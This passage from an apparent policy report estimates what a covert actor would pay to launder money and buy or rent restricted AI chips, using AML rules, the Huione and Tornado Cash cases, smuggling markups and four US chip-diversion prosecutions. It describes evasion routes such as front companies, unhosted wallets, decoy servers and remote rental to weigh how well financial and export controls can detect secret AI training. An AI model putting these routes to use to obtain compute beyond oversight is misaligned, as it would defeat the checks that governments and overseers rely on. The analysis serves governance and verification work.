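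The losses matter more near the frontier. In the cheapest case, an actor would need to take in $8.6 billion to have $8.1 billion left for the hardware. If half the money were frozen and the fee were 20 percent, it would need about $20 billion, which is more than North Korea has stolen in cryptocurrency since 2017.

The formula leaves out delay, which can cost as much as a fee. *RiskTagger* gives values that put the stolen ether at about $2,660 a coin at the time of the theft. Zhou's figures from eleven days later imply a price of about $2,400, a fall of 10 percent. The price could equally have risen, but a buyer who needs a fixed sum for chips by a certain date would have to allow for a fall.

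### Whether larger sums cost more

A buyer of a large cluster needs hundreds of millions of dollars at about the same time, whereas a drug gang can launder its income week by week. It is hard to tell whether this raises the price of laundering each dollar, because most of the court evidence concerns far smaller sums. In 2024, the median loss in American money laundering cases that ended in a sentence was $526,000, about 1/300 of the price of the 10²⁵ cluster.

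Some evidence suggests that large customers get better service. Chainalysis found that every type of Chinese-language service it studied handled high-value transfers first, and that the sellers of tainted coins cleared very large transfers in 1.6 minutes on average. But its "very large" category starts at $10,000, so this is weak evidence about how a customer with $100 million would be treated. The 1.6 minutes also covers only one step, which is why it is so much shorter than the 45 days for laundering the proceeds of a whole theft.

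North Korea's behaviour suggests that laundering larger sums takes more work. According to a second Chainalysis study republished by Asia Times, North Korean hackers move slightly over 60 percent of their funds by value in transfers below $500,000. Other thieves send most of theirs in amounts of $1 million to more than $10 million, even though they steal less. At under $500,000 each, moving 60 percent of $1.5 billion a single time takes at least 1,800 transfers.

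Bank accounts are a tighter limit. In a 2025 case described by the Congressional Research Service, American prosecutors allege that one operation used 150 companies and 170 bank accounts to launder about $20 million, or less than $120,000 per account. At that rate, laundering $162 million would take almost 1,400 accounts. Sze laundered several times that sum through his network, but he had to bribe bank employees to do it.

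Laundering a larger sum may therefore not raise the fee much, but it probably raises the chance of a freeze or exposure, if only because it takes more transfers and accounts.

An actor can reduce the problem by buying chips in instalments, but this delays the start. Spread over a year, the $162 million cluster would cost $13.5 million a month, about a third of what Chainalysis saw enter the Chinese-language networks on an average day in 2025. The $8.1 billion frontier cluster would cost $675 million a month, half of what those networks took in during an average month.

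## What money-laundering and cryptocurrency rules catch and miss

Launderers can charge fees because banks and exchanges turn away money they believe to be criminal. Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require these companies to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Without such rules, a thief could pay for chips from an ordinary account and lose almost none of the money to fees. The rules therefore support the argument's fourth premise, but mostly for actors whose money comes from crime.

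### What banks and exchanges must do

A bank must verify who a new customer is, which is called a know-your-customer (KYC) check. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify the beneficial owner, the person who really owns or controls it. The bank must also understand the purpose of the relationship (El Harras and Salahddine, 2025, *Tracking financial crime through code and law*). These duties come from the Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026) describes the Recommendations as soft law. They are not directly binding, but FATF assesses how well each country applies them, which strongly influences national law.

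Once the account is open, an American bank sends the authorities two main kinds of report. The first covers cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not they look suspicious. These reports help against a gang that deposits banknotes, but they would miss the buyer of a $162 million cluster, who would pay by electronic transfer. The second covers activity the bank finds suspicious. Software flags unusual patterns, and staff decide which have an innocent explanation. According to Pavlidis and colleagues, suspicion requires much less than proof, and confidentiality rules stop banks from tipping off the customer.

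These reports go to a financial intelligence unit, a government office that analyses them and passes leads to investigators. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) counts 166 such units that share information through a body called the Egmont Group. American institutions alone filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 budget year, more than 12,000 a day, and many of them concern innocent customers.

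FATF extended its standards to cryptocurrency businesses in 2018 and 2019. The best-known addition is the travel rule, which applies when a customer of one exchange sends coins to a customer of another. The sending exchange must give the receiving exchange the names of the sender and the recipient, and both exchanges must keep them. If a front company paid a chip dealer through two exchanges, investigators could later get both names from either exchange, but they would still have to find out who was behind the front company.

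The travel rule works much less well for transfers to or from an unhosted wallet, which is software the owner controls without a company in between. If both sides use one, no company has to check or report anything. FATF (2026) reports that 58 of the 66 governments that rated the risk of such direct transfers called it high. Only 31 of 133 said they collect data on such transfers.

### Finding the owner of a company

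A front company protects a covert programme only until someone connects it with its real owner. The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to give the Treasury a register of who owns most small companies. In March 2025 the Treasury's financial intelligence unit, FinCEN, exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners, which removed more than 99 percent of the companies the law had covered. Only foreign companies registered to do business in an American state still have to file, and they do not have to name American owners.

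American banks still have to ask most corporate customers to name anyone who owns 25 percent or more of the company and one person who controls it. The banks rely largely on the customers' own answers. A full register of owners would have let investigators compare those answers with another record, although a dishonest owner could have lied on the register too.

The European Union is tightening its rules through an AML Regulation that applies from 10 July 2027 and replaces much of the national law that now differs between member states. It keeps the 25 percent ownership threshold in most cases, caps cash payments to businesses at €10,000, and bans crypto companies from offering anonymous accounts or handling coins designed to hide transactions. A companion directive on ownership registers and supervision has the same main deadline. From 2028 a new authority in Frankfurt will directly supervise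 some of the riskiest financial companies.

Other European crypto rules already apply. Since 30 December 2024, the EU has applied the travel rule to crypto transfers of any size between companies. Its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires exchanges to hold a licence, and the last transition period for existing businesses ended on 1 July 2026.

### The American stablecoin law

Stablecoins matter more than other cryptocurrencies here because a buyer can use them like dollars and because, according to FATF in July 2026, they now feature in most of the illicit blockchain activity that investigators identify. The American GENIUS Act, which became law on 18 July 2025, generally allows only approved issuers to issue payment stablecoins in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a banking regulator, published the main rule for federally supervised issuers on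 21 October 2026. The Paypers' *OCC finalises GENIUS Act rule for stablecoin issuers* (2026) reports that the Act and the rule both take effect on 18 January 2027.

That rule covers reserves, redemption and licensing, but not money laundering or sanctions. FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, proposed a separate rule for those on 8 April 2026 (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). The proposal would require issuers to be technically able to block, freeze and reject forbidden transactions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT, Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*. It does not include the Act's customer identification requirements, which are a separate matter (Sidley, *FinCEN, Office of Foreign Assets Control Propose Anti-Money-Laundering Program and Sanctions Requirements*, 2026).

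Mondaq's *Implementing the GENIUS Act* (2026) reports that the proposed duties would start 12 months after the final rule is published. Even if the Treasury published the rule in December 2026 and kept that delay, the duties would not start until December 2027, almost eleven months after the Act takes effect. The wider crypto bill, the CLARITY Act, had stalled in the Senate by October, according to The Block's *First out the gate* (2026).

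The new rule would legally require American issuers to freeze coins when the authorities ask. It will probably change less than it seems to, because some large issuers already do this. A freeze also requires someone to have linked the coins to a crime or a sanctioned person, which is unlikely if the buyer's money is lawful.

### Laws on paper and in practice

By April 2026, assessors had rated 149 countries and territories on how well they apply FATF's crypto standards. They found one fully compliant, 51 largely compliant, 64 partially compliant and 33 non-compliant. FATF also surveyed governments about their own progress but did not verify the answers.

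| Step | Countries and territories | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Require crypto businesses to have a licence or registration | 95 of 130 | Survey |
| Have licensed or registered at least one | 76 of 130 | Survey |
| Have passed a travel rule law | 91 of 109 | Survey |
| Have acted on compliance with that law | 36 of 91 | Survey |
| Meet or mostly meet the standard on preventive measures, including the travel rule | 43 of 149 | Assessments |

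The totals differ because FATF did not ask every government every question. Some assessments are older than the survey, which may partly explain the gap between the 91 travel rule laws and the 43 good ratings. Even by their own account, 60 percent of the governments with a travel rule law have not yet taken any action on it.

Most countries in these totals have little crypto business. The countries that FATF considers important make up about 97 percent of the world market, so a few dozen good supervisors could cover most of it. But a thief can choose where to send stolen coins. FATF describes offshore exchanges that open accounts at licensed exchanges by posing as ordinary retail customers. The licensed exchange may then apply all the rules to that customer without knowing whose money it is handling.

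American banking history suggests that enforcement makes a large difference. The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law, had required reports since the early 1970s, but few banks complied before regulators began enforcing the requirement in 1985. According to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reporting, and also to more evasive behaviour by customers.

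### Huione and Tornado Cash

If rules raise the cost of laundering, the price or quality of laundering services should change when the authorities shut out an important provider. Two recent cases allow a rough test.

Huione Group was a Cambodian conglomerate with payment and crypto businesses. American authorities found that it had laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, an average of nearly $100 million a month. In October 2025 FinCEN completed a rule banning American banks from keeping accounts through which Huione could reach the dollar system.

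The marketplace linked to the group, Huione Guarantee, had already closed in May 2025, after the messaging service Telegram removed its channels. Elliptic found that many of its traders moved to a competitor, Tudou Guarantee, in which Huione had bought a stake. The closure inconvenienced Huione Guarantee's customers, but they still seem to have been able to find launderers. Chainalysis conservatively estimates that Chinese-language laundering networks handled at least $16 billion in 2025. The discounts of 10 to 20 percent on stolen coins date from about the same period, but without comparable earlier prices it is impossible to tell whether Huione's exclusion raised them.

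Huione also seems to have been a minor channel for North Korea. FATF attributes at least $37 million of the $4 billion to North Korean thefts, about 1 percent of what the country stole from 2022 to 2024. Tracing firms may have missed some of the money, but North Korea clearly had other ways to launder most of it.

After an issuer froze over $29 million in stablecoins in a wallet linked to Huione, the group launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze. FATF presents the launch as a direct reaction to the freeze. But a covert buyer can use such a coin only if a chip seller accepts it or someone exchanges it for money the seller will take. Most sellers would probably charge more to cover the risk, so the freeze may have raised costs even though the money kept moving.

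Tornado Cash is a harder case for the authorities because no company runs it. It is a mixer, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pools coins from many users so that outsiders cannot easily match deposits with withdrawals. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, saying people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, though that figure was close to the total that had passed through the mixer, lawful or not.

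Chainalysis found that deposits to Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixing service, fell by 68 percent in the 30 days after the US Treasury sanctioned it. But nobody could switch off the programs that run the service, and users came back. UN monitors reported that North Korea laundered $147.5 million through it in March 2024, and the analysis firm Flipside Crypto reported that deposits in the first half of that year exceeded those for all of 2023. An American appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had no power to sanction programs that nobody can own or change, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Most of the recovery came before the sanctions ended, so their removal cannot explain it.

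These figures measure volume and provide little information about price. The sanctions may still have made the service worse, because a mixer hides a large deposit well only if many other people are using it. A thief with $100 million would have found it harder to hide the money when deposits were a third of their usual level. This effect would not show up in the mixer's fees, and it faded as other users returned.

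Financial services that run as programs on a blockchain, known as decentralised finance, remain largely outside the rules. FATF applies its standards to them only if somebody controls them. Of the 142 governments that answered its questions on the subject, only two had licensed or registered such a service.

### How little money the authorities recover

The best-known criticism of anti-money-laundering rules is that they recover hardly any criminal money. The New Zealand researcher Ronald Pol argued in 2020 that they affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances, and that companies spend more than a hundred times as much on compliance as the authorities recover. Both the amount of criminal money and the cost of compliance are very uncertain. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that authorities in the EU froze or seized about 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds and finally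 confiscated about 1.1 percent.

Defenders of the rules reply that recovered money is a poor measure of their effect. It leaves out crimes that people do not commit because they could not use the proceeds, and fees that criminals pay to avoid losing the money. For a theft of $1.5 billion, recovering 0.1 percent returns $1.5 million, whereas fees of 10 to 20 percent cost the thief $150 million to $300 million.

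This reply seems right about the measure, but it does not prove that the rules work well. Thieves would have to accept some discount even without AML rules, because police can prosecute people who knowingly buy stolen coins. The fee also goes to another criminal. Drug cartels pay only 1 or 2 percent, less than they did before Chinese networks entered the business, even though governments tightened the rules over the same decades. Deterrence is even harder to measure, because deterred crimes leave no record.

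Even if authorities recovered no laundered money, the rules could still hinder a small group, which may have no access to a good launderer.

### When the money is clean

Anti-money-laundering rules are designed to find money that comes from crime or is meant for certain forbidden purposes or people. Secret AI development is not generally one of those purposes, so a bank may comply fully with the law and have nothing to report about a company or state that buys chips with lawful money.

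Some financial rules apply even to lawful money, including the ban on financing terrorism and the requirement that banks block payments to people and organisations under sanctions. American law also treats sending clean money into or out of the country as laundering if the sender intends to promote certain listed crimes, which include smuggling goods out of the United States. A buyer that breaks export controls may therefore commit a laundering offence without any criminal income. But a bank may not notice the offence, because a payment for smuggled chips can look just like a payment for lawful ones.

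The attacks of 11 September 2001 show how hard it can be to detect a plot from its payments. The American commission that investigated them estimated that the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000. About $300,000 passed through the hijackers' American bank accounts, and the commission's staff found nothing in those transactions that should have made the banks suspicious. Renting sixteen H100 chips for a year costs a similar amount. Banks now have better software and stricter duties, but the rental payment would probably look even more ordinary than the hijackers' transfers.

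Anti-money-laundering duties apply only to the kinds of business that the law lists. The EU's new regulation lists banks and dealers in jewellery and expensive cars, but not sellers of computer servers. A chip dealer has to obey export controls and sanctions, but unlike a bank, it does not normally have to investigate where a customer's money came from.

A government could close part of this gap by making unauthorised training a crime and adding it to the purposes for which financing is forbidden, as governments have done with terrorism. Banks would then have a legal reason to report suspicious purchases of computing power, but they would also need to know how to recognise them.

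### Weapons finance and warning signs for AI chips

The closest existing rules concern proliferation financing, meaning money for weapons of mass destruction. FATF's standards require countries to freeze the assets of people and organisations that the UN Security Council has listed in connection with such weapons. A separate 2004 Security Council resolution requires states to stop private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or financing attempts to do so, but AI models and data centres do not fall into any of these categories.

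The rules can still catch an AI programme because of who runs it. A bank must block a payment by a listed North Korean agency whether it is for missile parts or servers. The rules could also apply if somebody wanted a model to design a biological weapon, but only if the bank learned of that purpose. They do not cover a wealthy company with no weapons programme.

In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, published guidance on warning signs that advanced AI chips are being diverted. It told companies to look into a new customer's history and ownership, and to ask whether the data centre supposedly receiving the chips has enough power and cooling to use them. These questions are useful for sellers, but a bank can rarely answer them from a payment.

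In 2023, the bureau and FinCEN gave banks a label for suspicious activity reports about export-control evasion anywhere in the world. In 2024, the bureau warned banks that they can break the law by financing an export they know to be illegal. Both measures can apply to AI chips, but only if the sale breaks export controls. They would not help with a covert programme that buys its chips lawfully in its own country.

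FATF has begun to mention AI hardware, warning that criminals could run open-weight models on their own chips to avoid the safeguards of commercial services and automate fraud, hacking and the movement of money. It does not discuss money laundering as a way to pay for AI development.

### Payment records as a check on AI agreements

Some researchers have proposed using financial intelligence to verify an international AI agreement. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that governments require banks to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, monitor payments to known chip makers and compare payment records with customs data. They list front companies as the main way to avoid detection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes a similar suggestion that also covers purchases of raw materials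 and data centre components, and it rates the method as highly feasible within a year.

That rating is reasonable if it means that intelligence agencies could start soon, since many already collect financial information. It does not measure how many covert programmes they would find. Wasil and colleagues give the example of a bank report from the early 2010s that exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of over $100 million. Banks already look for bribery, so the case is better evidence about criminal money than about a lawful company's hidden project.

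A payment record normally shows who paid whom, how much and when. Over time, these records can reveal that apparently unrelated companies get their money from the same source, or that a small company is spending far more than it earns. They do not show whether the goods arrived, where the chips are now or what they are computing. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) likewise says that investigators cannot definitively identify ordinary financial crime from transaction data alone.

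Chip makers' accounts may also fail to identify the final user. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers and distributors, which resell them, so the final user may never pay Nvidia. Governments would need the resellers' records too.

Large purchases are the easiest to check because there are fewer of them. As an invented example, suppose companies make 5,000 large purchases of AI servers in a year, five of them for covert programmes. A screening system that flags 80 percent of the covert purchases and 2 percent of the lawful ones would catch four of the five covert purchases and raise about 100 false alarms, few enough for an intelligence agency to investigate them all. If the system also had to cover 500,000 lawful small purchases, the same error rate would add 10,000 false alarms. Screening is therefore better suited to finding a frontier cluster than a set of sixteen chips.

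A $162 million purchase may not look unusual at a large AI company. Anthropic spends that much on computing and infrastructure about every day and a half, so a hidden project inside such a company would be very hard to find by monitoring payments. A new company with no products and no known investors would attract more attention if it spent the same sum.

A government can order only its own banks to report payments. Financial intelligence therefore only partly belongs where Wasil and colleagues put it, among the methods that a state can use without the other side's permission. A state that buys domestic chips through its own banks may leave no record that foreigners can see. The United States has an advantage with dollar payments, because they usually pass through an American bank.

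The US Treasury set a precedent for looking further abroad after the September 2001 attacks, when it began searching the records of SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. A later US-EU agreement limits those searches to terrorism and its financing, so governments would need a new agreement before using the same data to check AI development.

International inspectors would probably depend on national agencies for this work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. It adds that states with weaker intelligence services could rely on states with stronger ones. This would make the system cheaper to set up, but countries might not trust an accusation based on records that only a rival has seen.

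Payment records would be much more useful alongside a register of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that owners register their AI chips and report each sale, and favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. If a company paid for 3,000 chips and registered 1,000, inspectors could ask about the other 2,000. Inspectors who found an undeclared site could also trace the payments for its equipment back to the owner and check whether the same source had funded other sites.

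## Buying or renting restricted computing power illicitly

An actor with usable money still needs somebody to sell or rent it the chips. The argument's fifth premise is that nobody can arrange this discreetly. Most of the evidence against this premise comes from China, where companies have spent years buying and renting chips that the American government wanted to keep from them.

### Whom the American chip rules restrict

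In October 2022 the United States sharply limited sales of advanced AI chips to China. A year later it tightened the limits to stop designers such as Nvidia from selling chips that fell just below them, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200 need an export licence for China, as do its newer Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300. The rules also cover companies elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

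The US government does grant some licences. In late 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. HeadTopics reports that between December 2025 and May 2026 his administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. Blackwell chips remained off limits.

These rules depend mainly on the buyer's location and ownership. An ordinary company in the United States or Germany can normally buy a thousand H100s without telling anyone what it will use them for. A covert actor that can pass for such a company needs no smuggler and pays the ordinary price, although the seller will keep a record of the front company's name and address.

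The smuggling of AI chips into China is still the best evidence of what it costs to acquire them secretly. It is probably the only large trade in which buyers pay extra to hide who receives the chips, and journalists and prosecutors have recorded some of the prices.

### The illicit markup

The illicit markup is the price of hardware bought through hidden channels divided by its ordinary price. The extra money pays middlemen for their work and their risk of prison, and the markup rises when chips are scarce.

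| Date | Hardware | Price in China | Approximate markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | One A100 | $20,000 | 2.0 |
| April 2024 | Servers with over 2,000 of Nvidia's best chips | $103 million, or at most $51,500 a chip | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| May 2025 | Eight B200s in a rack | Over 4 million yuan ($555,000) | 1.7 |
| July 2025 | Eight B200s in a rack | 3 to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000) | 1.5 |
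| December 2025 | A module of eight H200s | Over 1.75 million yuan ($250,000) | 1.2 |

Reuters reported the first and last of these prices, the New York Times reported the second, and the Financial Times reported the two for the B200. The Financial Times put the July 2025 price about 50 percent above the American price. The May markup assumes that the American price did not change between the two dates. The H200 price is compared with the roughly 1.5 million yuan that Chinese companies expected to pay Nvidia once sales became legal.

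The 2024 markup is the least certain. A smuggling case discussed below provides one ordinary price for comparison. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment cites a purchase order to an American manufacturer for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million. That is $281,000 a server, or about $35,000 a chip if each server held eight. Cottier and colleagues' server factor gives $41,000 a chip.

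Nearly all these prices come from sellers or traders who talked to reporters, so they are closer to advertisements than to records of sales. They suggest that the markup is usually between 1 and 2, and higher for the newest chips. Some evidence points to a lower figure. In September 2024 the Financial Times found that small Chinese cloud companies rented out a server with eight A100s for about $6 an hour, compared with about $10 from similar American companies. Some of those A100s may have reached China before the ban, but smuggled chips cannot have been very scarce if renting them cost less in China than in the United States.

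The markup in December 2026 may be quite different. Licensed sales should have lowered it for the H200, while the shortage of computing power and the new export rules described below should have raised it for Blackwell chips.

### The cost of losing the warranty

A smuggled server comes without the maker's warranty or support, as Nvidia often points out. After one recent arrest, a company spokesperson called smuggling "a losing proposition, legally, economically, and technically", as quoted in Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China*.

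Meta's account of training Llama 3 in 2024 allows a rough estimate of the warranty's value. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the run about 220 times. At the same rate, 3,200 chips would have about 72 such faults in 90 days. Even if every fault destroyed a chip, replacing all 72 at $51,500 each would cost $3.7 million, about 2 percent of the $162 million that the cluster costs when bought openly. Used or badly packed chips would fail more often, but spare parts would still cost much less than the markup.

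Repairs are also available, at least in China. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen repaired banned Nvidia chips and that one could handle up to 500 a month. Nvidia's point is more convincing about technical advice than about parts, because connecting thousands of chips to work on one model is difficult, and a buyer who can't call the manufacturer's engineers must hire people with the same knowledge.

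At 1.5 times the original price, the $162 million cluster would cost $243 million. A thief who loses 4 percent of the stolen money to asset freezes and pays a 20 percent laundering fee would have to steal about $316 million to buy it, roughly a fifth of what North Korea took from Bybit. The $8.1 billion frontier cluster would cost about $12 billion at the same markup, if anyone could smuggle that many chips to one buyer.

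### Four American prosecutions

Court cases provide better evidence than traders' claims, but an indictment or complaint is only an accusation. In the four cases below, guilt has been established only for two men and one company, all of whom pleaded guilty.

| Case | Hardware | Period | Payments cited | Laundering charges | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s allegedly exported, two more shipments stopped | September 2023 to November 2025 | Over $3.89 million in transfers from China | All four defendants | Four people charged, November 2025 |
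| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempts | October 2024 to May 2025 | Over $50 million in transfers from China | None announced | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two others charged, December 2025 |
| Supermicro employees | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | 2024 to 2025 | None announced | None | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one fugitive |
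| Greg Lui | Over $300 million of servers | 2023 to 2024 | Over $176 million from two Malaysian firms | One count of conspiracy | Arrested and arraigned, October 2026 |

Janford Realtor is the smallest case and the one with the most laundering charges. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), two of the four defendants owned the Florida company, which never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors allege that the group used it to buy chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They charged Hon Ning Ho with nine counts of money laundering, his supplier, Brian Raymond, with seven, and all four defendants with conspiracy to launder money. The money need not have come from crime, because the laundering law also covers legally obtained money used to promote smuggling.

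The clearest proof of smuggling came from Operation Gatekeeper, in which Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* values the chips they exported or tried to export at $160 million or more. CyberScoop, citing the plea agreement, makes the slightly stronger claim that Hao Global sold chips of that value to Chinese businesses. The government seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash during the investigation. Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, who had admitted nothing when the department announced the case. Prosecutors allege that Gong's workers relabelled chips under an invented brand name and that, after the authorities detained some of the goods, Yuan discussed what story to tell.

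By far the largest case involves Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, its Taiwan manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers in its own name and pass them on to China.

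Prosecutors in this case put a figure on only part of what reached China, at least $510 million of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. The true total may be much higher, but even this amount is about three times the cost of the $162 million cluster. News reports often give the size of the case as $2.5 billion, which is the value of everything the Southeast Asian company bought from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025.

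Supermicro and the government both tried to check where the servers were. In August 2025 Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 of them in the buyer's storage, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that these were non-working copies and that the real servers had already gone to China. The indictment alleges that in December Sun helped set up dummy servers again for a Commerce Department inspection, and that surveillance cameras recorded him doing it.

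In the autumn of 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His sentencing is set for September 2027. EconoTimes reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and that Chang is still at large. The government has not charged Supermicro or Nvidia.

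The last case is Greg Lui's. He owns Earthmade, a small Californian computer company. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes an FBI official saying that Lui allegedly sold to the Chinese government. Prosecutors allege that he told American manufacturers the servers were for Malaysia and Singapore, where exports did not require a licence at the time. The Los Angeles Times reports that the evidence includes bank records and emails. In one email, an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official that all 27 servers in one order had gone to China.

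### What the payments revealed, and when

In three of the four cases, prosecutors later cited records of large bank transfers that the banks had evidently let through. A smaller case shows why a bank might miss the problem. In 2025 prosecutors charged two people connected to ALX Solutions, a Californian company, with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. The company's export records named freight firms in Singapore and Malaysia, but the money came from other companies in Hong Kong and China, including one payment of $1 million, as Tom's Hardware reported. Anyone with both the shipping papers and the bank statements would easily see the mismatch, but a bank usually has only the statements.

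Prosecutors have explained more about how they built these cases than about how they discovered them. The time between shipment and arrest is clearer. The FBI arrested Lui in October 2026, at least 21 months after his alleged shipments ended in 2024. The first arrests in the Supermicro case came about ten months after the shipments of spring 2025. In the Janford case, the arrests came more than nine months after the completed exports, although officers had stopped two later shipments by then.

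Investigators often know about a scheme long before they arrest anyone, so these gaps are upper limits on how long the authorities took to notice. Even so, a 90-day training run could have fit within any of them, and arresting the smuggler afterwards would not have prevented the model from being trained.

### How many chips get through

In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its median estimate of 140,000 is nearly as many as the 161,000 H100s in the frontier example, though they went to many separate buyers. In July 2025 the Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls that spring.

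The prosecutions cover far fewer chips than the CNAS median. The three largest cases involve $510 million, $300 million and $160 million, a total of $970 million, which would buy about 28,000 chips at $35,000 each. That is a fifth of the CNAS median for 2024 alone, although the cases span three years. Either most smuggling goes unprosecuted or the CNAS median is too high. The CNAS range is so wide that it is hard to say how much each explanation contributes.

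Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China, but Nvidia now says that its work with the police has led to prosecutions. Huang once remarked that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly 1.8 tonnes and would not fit in a backpack, though freight companies can ship systems that heavy. Nvidia also argues that data centres built with smuggled chips are unreliable and uneconomic, which is harder to reconcile with the fact that buyers apparently kept ordering.

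Only detected cases become public, which biases the picture in several ways. Defendants may have been more careless than people who were not caught, so their methods and mistakes may not be typical. Prosecutors also prefer large cases, which makes the average scheme look larger than it is. The reported prices come from an open market with competing sellers, and a buyer who insisted on complete silence would probably pay more. Failed purchases are missing too, because a buyer who paid for chips and received nothing is unlikely to complain to the police.

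Some of the newest chips also get through. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 B300 servers had entered China.

### What a criminal or extremist group could copy

The Chinese buyers had advantages that a private group would lack. They were solvent companies or state bodies in a large country that did not enforce the American ban. They had to deceive American manufacturers and officials only until the chips arrived, and could then install them in an ordinary data centre, hire staff openly and use local repair shops. They could also pay by bank transfer from ordinary company accounts. A group whose programme is illegal where it operates has to keep hiding after it receives the chips.

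A smuggler who supplies Chinese companies expects repeat orders, which gives both sides a reason to deal honestly. But a group that wants one large delivery has little more to offer the seller once it has paid, and nobody to complain to if the servers never arrive. It also has to trust brokers who may be informers. If the group pays with stolen money, the broker takes on the risk of a second crime and will charge more.

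The largest scheme may have depended on insiders. Prosecutors say a co-founder of the manufacturer helped get the orders approved. Few criminal groups have such a contact, and without one, an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars from an unknown company with no data centre would raise questions.

Some of what the smugglers learned would also help a covert AI programme. Their cases suggest that sellers often accepted a plausible company name and destination, which a front company could exploit. Janford Realtor, nominally an estate agency, allegedly obtained 400 A100s. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so those chips equal roughly 125 H100s and could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than eight months at 40 percent utilisation.

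A group in a country without restrictions could buy a few hundred chips from ordinary dealers instead of smuggling them. The markup would be close to 1, and the main risk would be the paper trail. Buying thousands of chips is harder for a private group, because few sellers handle orders of that size and they all know their large customers. The Chinese grey market is the nearest comparison for a state under embargo, such as North Korea, and the markups in the table are probably a fair guide to what such a state would pay.

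The fifth premise is therefore false for Chinese companies and probably also for states that can trade through China. For a private group, the premise is weak if the group needs hundreds of chips and fairly strong if it needs tens of thousands.

### Renting through another country

Renting chips avoids both the purchase price and the smuggling. The customer sends data and instructions over the internet to chips in somebody else's data centre and gets the results back. American officials call this remote access. Until November 2026 it was the easiest way for a Chinese company to use banned chips, and it was apparently legal.

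The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the renting of American AI chips to Chinese customers in Southeast Asia to a 2023 rule by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rule barred sales of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly cover a data centre that kept the chips and sold computing time. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and data centres there rented them to Chinese customers.

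Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. This is strong evidence that renting abroad can support serious AI development. But the customers were mostly well-known companies that signed contracts and paid invoices, so it is weak evidence that anyone can do so secretly.

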